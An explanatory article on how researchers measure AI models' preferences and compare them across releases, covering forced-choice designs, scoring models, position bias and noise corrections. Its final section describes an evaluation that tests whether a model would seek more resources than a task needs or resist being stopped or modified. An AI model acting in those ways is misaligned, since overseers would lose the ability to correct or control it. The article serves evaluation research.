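# Measuring how AI models' preferences change between releases, and forecasting how the next release will behave

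## What is a model preference, and what changes when a new release comes out?

Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, are replaced often. In May 2026, OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's default model, GPT-5.3 Instant, with GPT-5.5 Instant. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) reported that paying users could keep the old model for three months. A new model usually scores higher on tests of ability, but it may also respond differently to the same request, for example by refusing a task the old model would do or by recommending a different product. Researchers study these differences as changes in a model's preferences, partly in the hope of identifying them before a new model reaches users.

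Amplifying, a company that tracks which products AI coding agents pick, asked two Anthropic models to "add caching" to the same Python project in its study *What Fable Actually Chooses*. A cache stores recent results so that a program doesn't have to compute them again. Claude Sonnet 4.5 proposed installing Redis, a widely used caching program. Claude Fable 5, a later release, wrote a simple cache of its own and noted that Redis could replace it later. Neither answer is wrong, so a test of ability wouldn't show the difference.

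### Preferences, stated and revealed

In this research, a preference is a model's disposition to choose one option over another under stated conditions. The term does not imply that the model feels anything. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) chose this definition for *AI Revealed Preferences*, a study of twenty models from ten providers, because they could measure a disposition from behaviour without first settling whether a model is conscious.

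A model's preferences can depend on the project it is working on. In Amplifying's data on Fable 5, the most frequent choice changes with the project's programming language and framework in 13 of 20 tool categories. A statement like "Fable prefers this database library" is therefore incomplete without the kind of project it applies to.

A preference ranking is an ordering of options that a researcher infers from many of a model's choices, and it may include how strong each preference is. Researchers usually use forced choices, which are questions that offer two options and require the model to pick one. Wang and colleagues gave each of twenty models 900 pairs drawn from 200 questions in ten categories, then used its choices to infer which categories it favoured. Requests to explain a concept ranked near the top for most models, and requests for product recommendations and for ethical judgements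 ranked low for all twenty.

A model's stated preference is what it says it would choose when its answer has no consequences. Its revealed preference is what it chooses when it must then carry out the choice. To measure revealed preferences, Wang and colleagues had each model name its pick on the first line of its reply and then do the task it had picked. Gu, Wang and Han (2025) had also claimed to measure revealed preferences, by telling a model that it controlled a runaway trolley and asking whom it would save. Wang and colleagues object that this is still a hypothetical, because the model's answer has no real effect.

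The experimenters' own design follows an idea from economics, that people choose more truthfully when they will receive what they pick. The analogy is loose, because money matters to people but nobody knows whether a long, dull task is any burden to a model. The experimenters also cut off the longest tasks after 300 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), without warning the models. The design is still useful in a narrower way, because the model's choice determines what it does next.

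### What lies behind a model's name

Developers train a model in two stages. In pretraining, they adjust its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds, until it predicts text well across a very large collection of writing. In post-training, they turn the model into an assistant, largely by giving it examples of good answers and rewarding answers that people or automatic checks rate highly. Either stage could produce a preference. Wang and colleagues had no access to versions of their models that had only been pretrained, so they could not test which stage produced the preferences they found.

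A release is a new model, or a new version of one, that a developer makes available. It doesn't have to be trained from scratch or given a new name. For example, OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe an October 2025 update in which the company trained GPT-5 Instant to recognise distress in users more accurately and kept the name.

Firms that build on a model send it requests through an interface called an API, and each request includes a model name. Some names refer to a snapshot, a version that the provider says it will not change. Others are aliases, which the provider can point at a newer version. The two can look alike. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot of that model, while claude-sonnet-4-6 is itself a snapshot, because Anthropic stopped putting dates in snapshot names between the two releases.

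Providers differ in how much warning they give of model changes. Google switches its "latest" aliases at every new release and sends an email two weeks ahead. It says only that its stable models "usually don't change". According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the alias chat-latest appeared on May 5, 2026 and moved to a newer snapshot on May 28, June 24 and August 6. A firm that used chat-latest throughout that period sent its requests to four versions under one name. The firm could have learned this from the changelog, but its customers would have had no notice unless the firm told them.

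A model's behaviour can also change while its weights stay the same. Between the user and the weights are a router that directs requests, classifiers that screen them for safety, and code that picks each word from the model's output. Anthropic warns that updates to these parts occasionally produce minor differences in behaviour. In February 2026, OpenAI rebuilt the software that runs GPT-5.2 to make the model about 40% faster, without changing the weights, and in March it fixed a bug in how GPT-5.4 handles images.

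ChatGPT's behavior also depends on settings that OpenAI can change without releasing a new model. In January 2026, OpenAI made GPT-5.2 Instant's tone more conversational by changing its system prompt, the instructions that precede every conversation. The same month, it reduced how long GPT-5.2 Thinking spends on a problem at some settings. It also lowered the "Extended" setting by mistake and restored it on February 4, so people who had chosen extended thinking got less of it for more than three weeks. The weights behind a snapshot are thus the only part that users can expect to stay the same, and they have to take the provider's word for that.

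### Four kinds of stability

Suppose a test finds that one release favours Redis and the next favours a handwritten cache. The new release may be the cause, but the older model might also have answered differently on a second try or to a reworded request, or its name might have pointed to a different model by the date of the second test. The main interest here is stability across releases, and interpreting it requires some idea of how much answers vary for the other three reasons.

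The same model can give different answers when asked the same question twice. Models choose each token partly by chance, and a setting called temperature controls how much. Setting it to zero should remove chance, but Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) point out in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* that answers can vary even then, because the load on a provider's machines affects how they group requests and carry out the arithmetic.

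How much repetition matters depends on the model and the question. Amplifying asked two Anthropic models which service to use for feature flags, the switches that turn parts of a program on and off. Fable 5 named PostHog nine times out of nine. Claude Opus 4.8 named PostHog five times, LaunchDarkly three times and Statsig once. If chance alone produced that split, two single answers from Opus 4.8 would name different products 57% of the time, and a careless tester who took them for answers from two releases would report a change. (The true figure may be lower. Amplifying ran each prompt three times per project, so nine answers must span several projects, and some of the split may reflect those.)

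Rewording a question can matter as much as repeating it, and the simplest rewording is to swap the two options. Several of the models that Wang and colleagues tested had a strong position bias, meaning they tended to pick an option because of where it appeared in the prompt. For six of the twenty models on everyday questions, and seven on work tasks, the bias was large enough that a model choosing between two options it liked equally would pick the one in the favoured position about 76% of the time or more. Wang and colleagues randomised the positions and estimated the bias separately, so their rankings account for it. If a test always lists the options in the same order, and the old release tends to pick the first option while the new one tends to pick the second, the results will appear to show a reversed preference when only the position bias has changed.

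A model's behaviour can also change while its name stays the same. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2024) found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed substantially over several months in accuracy, formatting and safety behaviour. Leshin and colleagues built a monitor for such changes. It sends 800 very short requests to a service every few hours and tests statistically whether the distribution of answers has changed. In tests with deliberate alterations, the monitor detected a change in the model, its version, the software running it or the numerical precision of its weights at the next round, but took 18 rounds to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

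In November 2025 the monitor tracked Kimi K2, a model that several companies host. It detected no changes in the service run by Moonshot, which created the model, but it registered a change in nearly every round at another host, DeepInfra. This is good evidence that models served under the same name can behave differently. It is weaker evidence about preferences, because the monitor reacts to any shift in the answers, including changes in phrasing that may not affect what the model picks.

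A new release brings all of these sources of difference at once, and the caching example shows how far one can separate them. Chance probably doesn't explain the first answer, because Amplifying found Redis in 93% of Sonnet 4.5's caching picks on a Python project. The date is harder to rule out, since Amplifying collected Sonnet 4.5's answers in February 2026 and Fable 5's in June. Both models worked inside Claude Code, a coding program that Anthropic also updates, so changes to the program could explain some of the difference.

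### Order and level

Even in a clean comparison, two releases can look "stable" or "changed" depending on what we compare. For example, we could compare three imaginary releases by the share of each kind of request that they refuse.

| Kind of request | Release A | Release B | Release C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug dosages | 2% | 4% | 20% |
| Legal threats | 5% | 10% | 10% |
| Lock-picking | 10% | 20% | 5% |
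| Malware analysis | 20% | 40% | 2% |

From A to B, every refusal rate doubles and the order stays the same, so the rank correlation, which measures how closely two rankings agree on a scale from −1 to 1, is exactly 1. But a firm that sends 1,000 requests of each kind would see its refusals rise from 370 to 740. From A to C, the total stays at 370 but the order reverses, so the rank correlation is −1. Someone who watched only the total would miss that the model had become much more helpful to the firm's malware analysts.

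A forced choice doesn't reveal the doubling because it makes the model pick one of two requests, and a model that has grown less willing to do either can still pick the same one. Rankings built from forced choices therefore describe the order of a model's preferences, and perhaps their relative strength, but predicting how often it will refuse requires counting refusals.

Real data show the same split. In Amplifying's February study of three earlier Claude models, shadcn/ui got 90% of the picks for interface components, the ready-made buttons and menus of a web page. With Fable 5 it got 52%. The hosting service Vercel fell from 77% of deployment picks to 50%. Both still rank first in their categories, but shadcn/ui only narrowly. It got 11 of 21 picks, and the other ten all went to a rival called Mantine, in a single type of project, so one pick the other way would have put Mantine ahead.

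### Product behaviour, and who needs to know it in advance

Product behaviour is what a model does in ordinary use, including what it refuses, recommends, builds and approves. It is not the same as a preference measured in an experiment. All twenty models in the study by Wang and colleagues ranked requests for product recommendations low when they could answer something else instead. Yet two of them, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6, both picked a software tool hundreds of times in Amplifying's February study, when developers' requests called for one. Ranking such requests low did not lead the models to refuse them, because in ordinary use a model rarely has another request to choose instead.

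Developers have the most direct reason to want a forecast, since they can still change the model before launch. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a snapshot of its o4-mini model less than a week after deploying it. The update was meant to improve the length of the model's answers, but automatic monitoring detected a rise in flagged content. A good forecast would have predicted this rise before deployment. Axios observes that even subtle shifts in a chatbot's tone can set off a backlash.

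Firms that use the models cannot keep a tested version indefinitely. OpenAI's *Deprecation notice* set October 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for a batch of older models, including dated snapshots of GPT-4, GPT-4o and o1 that a cautious firm would have chosen. When OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT in March 2026, existing conversations continued automatically with newer models. OpenAI's *What to expect when models change* tells users that even subtle differences may affect their workflows.

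Outside evaluators, who test a model's safety without working for its developer, get results for a particular version of the model. Leshin and colleagues warn that earlier safety validation may no longer apply after an unannounced change. An announced release raises the same doubt, and evaluators then have to decide which tests to repeat first.

Companies whose products models recommend have a commercial stake in what the models prefer. In *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, Ong and Vikati (2026) argue that a coding agent has become a gatekeeper because it installs the tool it picks and writes the code around it, often before a person has compared the alternatives. Their company, Amplifying, sells this kind of measurement to software vendors, so it has an interest in the claim. But LaunchDarkly, which sells feature-flag software, got three of nine picks from Opus 4.8 and none from Fable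 5 on the same question. A vendor in that position would want to know which of the two models the next release will resemble.

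## How is a model's preference ranking measured?

To rank a model's preferences, researchers write a set of options, ask the model to choose between pairs of them, and calculate a score for each option so that the scores fit the choices as closely as possible. They then test the scores on pairs they had set aside. Small decisions at each step can change the result, and some researchers doubt that a model has a single ranking.

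### Writing the options and asking about them

An option can be anything that fits into a sentence. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin et al., 2025) uses 500 descriptions of possible events, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (Jee and Shaw, 2026) uses the titles and release years of 200 films.

The number of pairs grows much faster than the number of options. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) covers all 10,296 pairs of 144 scenarios, and asking about each pair ten times took 102,960 requests. With 500 options there are 124,750 pairs, so Mazeika and colleagues asked about only some of them. They started with a random set of pairs in which every option appeared equally often and fitted provisional scores. They then added pairs whose options had close scores and had appeared in few comparisons, and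 fitted the scores again. Close pairs are more informative, because asking again adds little once a model has clearly preferred the kayak to the asteroid.

Jee and Shaw also used earlier results to choose later pairs. They point out that a film that wins early gets more comparisons later, so a fluke at the start could influence the rest. They ran the procedure five times on each model to see whether the rankings agreed.

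Researchers usually measure preferences with forced choices. Mazeika and colleagues describe two states of the world, label them A and B, ask which one the model would prefer, and tell it to reply with the letter alone. A model that may answer freely will often hedge, because post-training discourages it from giving opinions, and researchers then can't tell which option it prefers. But a forced choice makes a model pick an option even when it has no preference. *Mind the Gap* (2026) reports an experiment that also allowed the answers "equal" and "depends", and many of the models' preferences were weak, undecided or dependent on context.

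Repeating a question helps separate weak preferences from strong ones. Mazeika and colleagues gave a model each prompt ten times at a temperature of 1.0, so a 6–4 split counts as a weaker preference than a 10–0 split. Jee and Shaw set the temperature to 0, where their models gave the same answer at least about 96% of the time, so repeating questions would have added little information. They instead measured a preference's strength by how each film fared in comparisons with many others.

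Each pair should also appear in both orders, because a model may favor an option for its position in the prompt. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, offered a small Qwen3 model $20,000 in six months or a larger sum in ten years. In some prompts they gave a deadline that only the earlier payment could meet. The model still picked the later payment 47% to 53% of the time. A closer analysis showed that this near-even split came from the model picking by position, not from indecision.

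Finally, researchers must decide how to count refusals and garbled replies. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) counts each one as half a vote for each option. *STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) treats them as missing in its study of the values of open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download). This decision matters most for options that a model dislikes. If the model refuses to choose between two harmful tasks, half-votes make the tasks look equally attractive, while leaving the refusals out makes both scores depend on the few questions the model did answer.

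### Turning picks into scores

The Bradley–Terry model gives each option a score, written θ. The probability that a model picks option i over option j depends on the difference between their scores. A further term, β, allows for position bias. We add it when i comes first and subtract it when i comes second:

$$P(i \text{ over } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \theta_j \pm \beta)}}$$

Suppose a model picks option X over option Y 80% of the time when X comes first and 60% of the time when X comes second. The arithmetic is easier in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, because the model's preference and its position bias add together on that scale.

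| Position of X | Picks X | Odds | Log-odds | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80% | 4 to 1 | 1.39 | θ difference + β |
| Second | 60% | 3 to 2 | 0.41 | θ difference − β |

The preference for X is half the sum of the two log-odds, or 0.90, and the position bias is half their difference, or 0.49. Converting 0.90 back into a probability gives 71%, the rate at which the model would pick X if position had no effect. Some studies instead report preferences in Elo points, the unit of chess ratings. One unit of log-odds is about 174 Elo points, so X leads Y by about 156. The measured lead would have been 241 points if X had always been shown first, and 70 if X had always been shown second.

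The plain average of 80% and 60% is 70%, which is close enough here. The two methods differ more when one rate is extreme. For 99% and 50%, the plain average is about 75%, while the log-odds method gives 91%. The higher figure is correct only if, on the log-odds scale, coming first helps an option exactly as much as coming second hurts it.

With many options, a computer searches for the scores that make the model's answers most probable. Jee and Shaw leave out β and randomise the order of each pair. Randomising stops the bias from favouring any particular film, but the bias still adds noise to the scores.

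Mazeika and colleagues use a Thurstonian model, which goes back to a 1927 paper by L. L. Thurstone. It treats the value of an option as variable. Each time the option comes up, its value is a fresh draw from a bell curve with mean μ and spread σ, and the model picks whichever option has the higher draw. The probability of picking x over y is then

$$P(x \text{ over } y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

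where Φ converts the result into a probability using the standard bell curve.

If all the spreads are equal, this gives nearly the same results as Bradley–Terry. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) fixes every spread at 1. *Utility Engineering* gives each outcome its own spread, so the scores can reflect that a model is consistent about some outcomes and erratic about others. For example, if two outcomes have means one point apart and both spreads are 1, the model picks the outcome with the higher mean 76% of the time. If one spread is raised to 3, that falls to 62%. The formula has no term for position bias, so the experimenters average over the two orders before fitting it.

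### Choosing a zero

Both formulas use only the differences between scores. Adding five points to every option's score would not change any prediction, so researchers have to decide where zero is. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* sets the average score to zero. But the average depends on which tasks are on the list, so adding ten tasks that a model dislikes raises the scores of all the other tasks.

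An option with a known meaning makes a better zero. Anthropic used one in its system card for Claude 4, the report on tests and risks that it published with the model. *Do LLMs Have Stable Preferences?*, a study of GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, does the same. Its list of tasks includes "Do nothing", with a score fixed at zero, so a positive score means that the model picks a task over "Do nothing" more than half the time.

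Fixing "do nothing" at zero can also reveal a change that forced choices between tasks would miss. If a new release is less willing to take on any task, and every task loses one point relative to doing nothing, every score falls by one, whereas scores centred on the average hardly move. The method assumes that "do nothing" means the same to both releases. Even within one model, scores measured from this zero don't always add up. When each option consisted of two tasks in a row, Haiku 4.5 ranked doing nothing above some sequences of tasks that it had individually ranked above doing nothing.

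### Checking the scores on unseen pairs

A computer can fit scores to any set of answers, even random ones. To check whether the scores mean anything, researchers leave some pairs out of the fitting and count how often the scores predict the model's choices on those pairs. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* holds back 5% of pairs. Jee and Shaw divide their pairs into five parts and predict the choices in each part using scores fitted to the other four.

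Another check is whether the model's preferences are transitive. A model that prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. If it prefers C to A instead, the three choices form a cycle. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three options.

Passing these checks shows that one scale summarises the choices well, but not what the scale measures. A model that always picked the option whose first letter came earlier in the alphabet would produce no cycles, and its scores would predict unseen pairs almost perfectly. It therefore helps to include pairs with an obvious right answer. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* includes outcomes that differ only in how many members of a group are saved, and checks whether saving more gets a higher score. The average rank correlation between the number saved and the score was 0.9998.

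### Utility Engineering

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether a model's choices are consistent with a single scale of value, which economists call a utility function. In their main text, they count 18 open-weight models and five proprietary ones, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but their appendix lists 28 open-weight models. They compared the results with each model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

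The more capable models were more coherent on every measure. They were more decisive, and they stuck to their choices more often when the options swapped places. Cycles became rarer and fell below 1% of random triples for the largest models. Their fitted scores also predicted unseen choices more accurately. In the larger models, a simple statistical probe recovered much of the ranking from the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while reading an outcome. The experimenters also asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted score more than 60% of the time.

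The share of triples that form cycles depends partly on which outcomes are being compared. Many random triples from these 500 outcomes must be easy to rank, because they mix small gifts with global disasters. Jee and Shaw used a procedure that favoured closely matched films and found cycles in 3.8% to 12.7% of triples, even though their models included the much later GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

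Mazeika and colleagues also conclude that position bias, where a model picks whichever option comes first, is a strategy the model has learned for expressing indifference. GPT-4o picked the first option when choosing between $3,000 and a car, but in both orders it preferred $10,000 to the car and the car to $1,000. As further support, they show that averaging over the two orders makes the fitted scores better at predicting unseen choices.

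Averaging is clearly worthwhile, but the evidence for a learned strategy is weaker. A constant bias toward the first option would also show up only in close calls, as the bias did with GPT-4o. With a β of 2, a model would pick the first of two equally good options 88% of the time. If one option were better by 5 points, the model would pick it at least 95% of the time in either order.

The scores of different models also became more alike as the models grew. Mazeika and colleagues call this utility convergence and suggest that it comes from pretraining on overlapping data. Measurement noise could explain some of the trend, because small models answer less consistently, and noisy scores correlate poorly even when the underlying preferences are similar. The trend would be more convincing if it held after correcting for how consistent each model's scores are across repeated measurements.

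The study's best-known result is a set of exchange rates between lives in different countries. The experimenters asked about saving different numbers of people in each country and fitted a curve for each, in which utility rises with the logarithm of the number saved. They then calculated how many lives in one country were worth one life in another. GPT-4o appeared to value one Japanese life as much as about ten American lives.

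An exchange rate like this depends on accurate preference strengths as well as the right order. If the utility of N people is *a* ln N + *b*, an error of δ in the utility multiplies the number of people by e^(δ/a). If *a* is 0.5, for example, an error of 0.5 changes the exchange rate by a factor of 2.7. The order of two countries could therefore be right even if the ratio of ten to one was far off.

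Mazeika and colleagues tested whether changes in the prompt affected the scores, but only in GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typos, reworded the questions and relabeled the options. The scores stayed highly correlated across all these changes. The rankings also hardly changed when the questions came after long software engineering logs, which contained a bug report, code and the model's own fix.

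To look for gradual drift, the researchers tracked seven outcomes at ten points as more of the log appeared. In GPT-4o mini, the trend lines had slopes between −0.06 and 0.07. If those slopes are per measuring point, the largest drift totals about 0.6 on a scale from roughly −3 to 3. The test shows that a ranking can stay stable despite a large amount of irrelevant text. But the final question was still the same abstract forced choice, so the test doesn't show that the models would have the same preferences when their work required a decision.

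The models in *Utility Engineering* all date from 2024 or earlier. Newer work confirms that the method can produce orderly scores, as the near-perfect results on numbers of lives show, but gives less support to the idea that a model's scores stay the same across situations. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports that a model's deployment context changes how it ranks countries. Together with the software logs, this suggests that a ranking can be unaffected by irrelevant text and still depend on the model's task.

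### Is there a single ranking to measure?

The format of the answer can change the scores. *Do LLMs Have Stable Preferences?* gave GPT-5 mini and Haiku 4.5 pairs of tasks and had them choose between the tasks in two formats. In the first, the model wrote freely, and another model read its reply to identify its choice. In the second, the model had to return structured data naming one of the two tasks. Using five wordings of each comparison reduced the effect of any single phrase.

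Every task stayed on the same side of "do nothing" in both formats and both models. But the sizes of the scores often differed a lot, and for some tasks the uncertainty ranges didn't overlap. The write-up speculates that free text gives a model more room to reason before it chooses. Free text also lets a model refuse, which both models often did when they disliked both tasks.

Agreement about which tasks beat doing nothing was fairly easy to reach, because ten of the twelve tasks were the five that Claude Opus 4 had liked most and the five it had liked least in Anthropic's tests. The most-liked tasks included a short poem, and the least-liked included a plan for a lethal virus. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether the answer format would change the order of two ordinary tasks. It does show that a difference in scores between two releases is hard to interpret if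 the experimenters changed the format in between.

Chetvergov and colleagues compared different kinds of question about the same 5,144 situations, using 35 set-ups of open-weight models. Each model rated possible responses one at a time, chose between pairs of responses in both orders, and wrote a response of its own. The researchers then used each kind of answer to rank ten basic values from psychology, such as security, benevolence and power.

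Only 17 of the 35 set-ups gave enough usable answers to compare all three rankings. The median rank correlation was 0.73 between ratings and choices, 0.50 between choices and free answers, and 0.43 between ratings and free answers. In one case, GLM-4.7 gave its highest rating to a response about support and financial advice. When choosing between pairs, it picked a different response in all eight comparisons that included it. Its free answer was about legal options, safety and regaining control. The order of the options affected the choices in all 18 set-ups with enough data to test it.

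The low correlations for free answers may be partly due to the scoring. A rating or a choice can be read directly, but another program has to infer which values a free answer expresses. The main scoring method found no value in almost half of the free answers, and other methods often labelled the same texts differently. *GYROval* (2026) also points out that the study leaves out proprietary models, because part of its analysis needs access to a model's internal states.

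Ratings and choices do not have that problem, but they agree only partly. In the median set-up, the higher-rated response won about 73% of the choices, counting tied ratings as half. A rating measures whether a response is acceptable by itself, while a choice measures what the model gives up to get it. People can also find two things equally acceptable and still prefer one.

Surveys of opinions and values face a similar objection. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) examined studies that use such surveys to decide which culture a model is closest to. These studies assume that the result reflects the model rather than the design of the test, that agreement with a culture on a few issues predicts agreement on others, and that a prompt can reliably make a model represent a given culture. Khan and colleagues tested all three assumptions and concluded that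 current methods have significant limitations. Their work is about cultural alignment, so it doesn't settle whether a carefully repeated forced choice is reliable, but it does mean that researchers have to show that each new test is reliable.

A different objection accepts that the choices have a structure but denies that one ranking can describe it. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, suggest that a model may draw on several rankings, each of them consistent. Voting theory shows how this could produce cycles. Suppose a model uses each of these three orders a third of the time:

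- A, then B, then C
- B, then C, then A
- C, then A, then B

A beats B in two of the three orders, B beats C in two, and C beats A in two, so the totals form a cycle even though each order is consistent.

To test this idea, Chawla and colleagues asked seven open-weight models about four sets of 50 items. The models judged which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a runaway car should hit, which of two cities had more people and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. The researchers used four wordings of the questions and presented each pair in both orders. The models' answers were more inconsistent than one ranking with random noise could explain, even within a single wording and order. For example, GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

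They then extended the Bradley–Terry model to allow several rankings:

$$P(i \text{ over } j) = \sum_k \pi_k \left[\frac{\alpha_k}{2} + (1-\alpha_k)\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_{ik}-\theta_{jk})}}\right]$$

Here π_k is the share of choices that follow ranking k, and α_k is the share of those choices that the model makes at random. In most combinations of model and task, the best fit used more than one ranking. A user who asks once gets an answer from only one of these rankings, so two users could get quite different answers from a model whose average ranking looks stable.

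A model with a single ranking can still fail the statistical test, which relies on a strict rule: if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A should beat C at least as often as the higher of those two win rates. Bradley–Terry scores always obey this rule, but the scores in *Utility Engineering* can break it because each outcome has its own spread. For example, suppose three outcomes have means of 1, 0.5 and 0, and spreads of 0.1, 0.1 and 3. The first beats the second almost every time but beats the third only 63% of the time, which breaks the rule even though the three have a clear order. Full cycles like the one in GPT-OSS 20B are better evidence for several rankings, provided they appear more often than expected by chance.

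A model can also have several rankings without having several sets of values. In DeepSeek-R1 14B's main ranking of 50 cities by size, Denver was 41st, but it was third in two other rankings, which together account for 41% of the model's choices. Chawla and colleagues attribute this to persistent confusion about particular facts, and a model could be similarly confused about jokes or moral dilemmas.

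Predictions on unseen pairs give the idea some support. In most cases, several rankings predicted at least as well as a single one. The gains were largest for the moral dilemmas and the half-lives, and small or absent for cities and jokes, even though five of the seven models appeared to use more than one ranking for jokes. Nobody has yet confirmed the separate rankings by other means, such as studying the models' reasoning. The models were also fairly small, with 7 to 35 billion weights, and Mazeika and colleagues found that coherence increases with size. A single ranking was enough for Gemma 4 31B, one of the two largest, in three of the four tasks.

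Jee and Shaw designed their film study with such doubts in mind. They set pass marks before the analysis and tested eight models from four companies, with 20,000 comparisons for each model. When they repeated the procedure on the same model, the average rank correlation between runs ranged from 0.83 to 0.93. They then asked four of the larger models which film they "like more" or which was "closer to your taste", and those rankings correlated with the original at 0.84 to 0.88 on average. So rewording the question changed the rankings little more than repeating the procedure did.

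The choices also fitted a single scale well. Cycles were rarer than in simulations that drew random choices from the fitted Bradley–Terry scores, where 16% to 20% of triples formed a cycle. The scores predicted 69% to 83% of unseen choices, which is 82% to 90% of the highest accuracy possible given that the models did not always choose consistently.

These results are good evidence against the view that rankings are mere artefacts of the prompt. They don't contradict Chawla and colleagues, who used smaller models and a stricter rule than the absence of cycles. Films may also be an unusually easy subject. Critics and audiences have publicly ranked them many times, and a film's user rating on IMDb was the strongest single predictor of its score. A model could give stable answers about films by reproducing those rankings, which it couldn't do for options that nobody has ranked.

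The film study also shows how much a ranking can depend on the question. When Jee and Shaw asked which film the model would recommend to a general audience, the resulting ranking correlated with the others at only about 0.26 to 0.31. They had expected a difference, since a critic can love one film and recommend another to most people. But the gap is large enough that someone who wants to know which films a model will recommend would do better to ask it for recommendations.

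## How can the rankings of two releases be compared?

Two rankings of the same options rarely match exactly, even when both come from the same model. Comparing two releases therefore requires a measure of how closely their rankings agree and an estimate of how much two rankings from an unchanged model would differ.

### Two measures of agreement

Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, uses the number of places each option moves between the two rankings. For n options without ties, where option i moves d_i places,

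$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Kendall's rank correlation, τ, uses pairs of options instead. If C is the number of pairs that appear in the same order in both rankings, and D the number that appear in opposite orders,

$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{C+D}$$

The two measures agree when two rankings are identical or fully reversed, but differ for rankings between those extremes. Suppose an old release ranks six tasks in the order A, B, C, D, E, F.

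| New release's order | Spearman's ρ | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D, E, F | 1 | 1 |
| B, A, C, D, F, E | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| B, C, D, E, F, A | 0.14 | 0.33 |

In the last row, task A drops from first place to last and the other five keep their order. Spearman's formula squares the distance each task moves, so one large drop lowers Spearman's coefficient more than Kendall's. Kendall's is easier to interpret when the data are forced choices, because the share of pairs in the same order is (1 + τ)/2. A τ of 0.73 means the two rankings agree on 87% of pairs.

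Either correlation also depends on which options are listed. If a list mixes small gifts with global disasters, almost any two models will put the disasters last, and the correlation will be high even if they disagree about every gift. A correlation of 0.9 on such a list may show less agreement than 0.7 on a list of similar tasks.

### Correcting for noise

A correlation between two releases' rankings means little unless we also know how well repeated runs of each release correlate. In Jee and Shaw's film study, repeated runs on one model correlated at only 0.83 to 0.93 on average, so two releases whose film rankings correlated at 0.85 could have identical preferences.

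The usual correction treats each measured score as a true score plus random error. The errors spread the scores out without making them agree, and so they lower the correlation. To undo this, we need each release's retest reliability, which is the correlation between its ranking and a second ranking of the same model. If the observed correlation between releases A and B is r_AB, and their reliabilities are r_AA and r_BB,

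$$r_{\text{true}} \approx \frac{r_{AB}}{\sqrt{r_{AA}\, r_{BB}}}$$

Suppose the rankings of two releases correlate at 0.72, and their reliabilities are 0.90 and 0.80. The denominator is √(0.90 × 0.80), or about 0.85, which is the correlation we would expect if the two releases had identical preferences. Dividing 0.72 by 0.85 gives a corrected correlation of about 0.85. The two results match only because 0.90 × 0.80 equals the observed correlation in this example. Noise therefore accounts for roughly half of the gap between 0.72 and 1, and the rest is the estimated real change.

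This formula is only approximate for ranks. Noise often swaps options with nearly equal scores but rarely swaps distant ones, so the errors vary in size across the ranking. The formula also requires the errors in the two releases to be independent. If a certain wording pushes both releases towards the same option, that shared error raises the observed correlation, and the corrected value overstates how similar the releases are. The reliabilities are also estimates. If both had been estimated at 0.70, the corrected correlation would have been 1.03, which is impossible because a correlation can't exceed 1.

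Reliability also depends on what changes between the two measurements. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) put 20 moral dilemmas to ten models and sent some identical prompts again days or weeks later. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same answer 97.5% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 98.8%, and GPT-5.6 Luna only 85.6%. Luna's rate is about what we would expect from a model that gives its most common answer 92% of the time on every question. Individual answers can be quite noisy even when the average barely changes. Luna's average position on the dilemmas moved by only 0.001 on a scale from −1 to +1.

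Changing the wording had a much larger effect. Huang also built a second version of the test, which reversed the questions differently. Between the two versions, Haiku 4.5's average position moved by 0.22 and Sonnet 4.5's by 0.18, compared with at most 0.007 when the prompts were identical. Three models took both versions, and each model's positions on individual dilemmas correlated at 0.75 to 0.82 across the two. These correlations are rough because they rest on at most 18 dilemmas, and the interval for Sonnet 4.5 runs from 0.18 to 0.93. But they suggest that repeating the same prompts can make a ranking look more reliable than it is. To support a claim about a model's preferences in general, the second measurement should use different wordings.

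### Designing the comparison

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a method that handles most of these problems. The method measures how often a model gives the safe or intended answer, which Kaplan calls the aligned answer. This is a rate, not a ranking, but the same precautions apply to both.

The test has three sets of prompts. Thirty questions test whether the model would take more resources, access or influence than its task needs, and another thirty test whether it would accept being stopped or modified. The other 35 prompts are harmful requests that it should refuse. An AI model wrote six paraphrases of each question in the first two sets, so that the result doesn't depend on one phrasing. An AI model also sorts the replies into categories.

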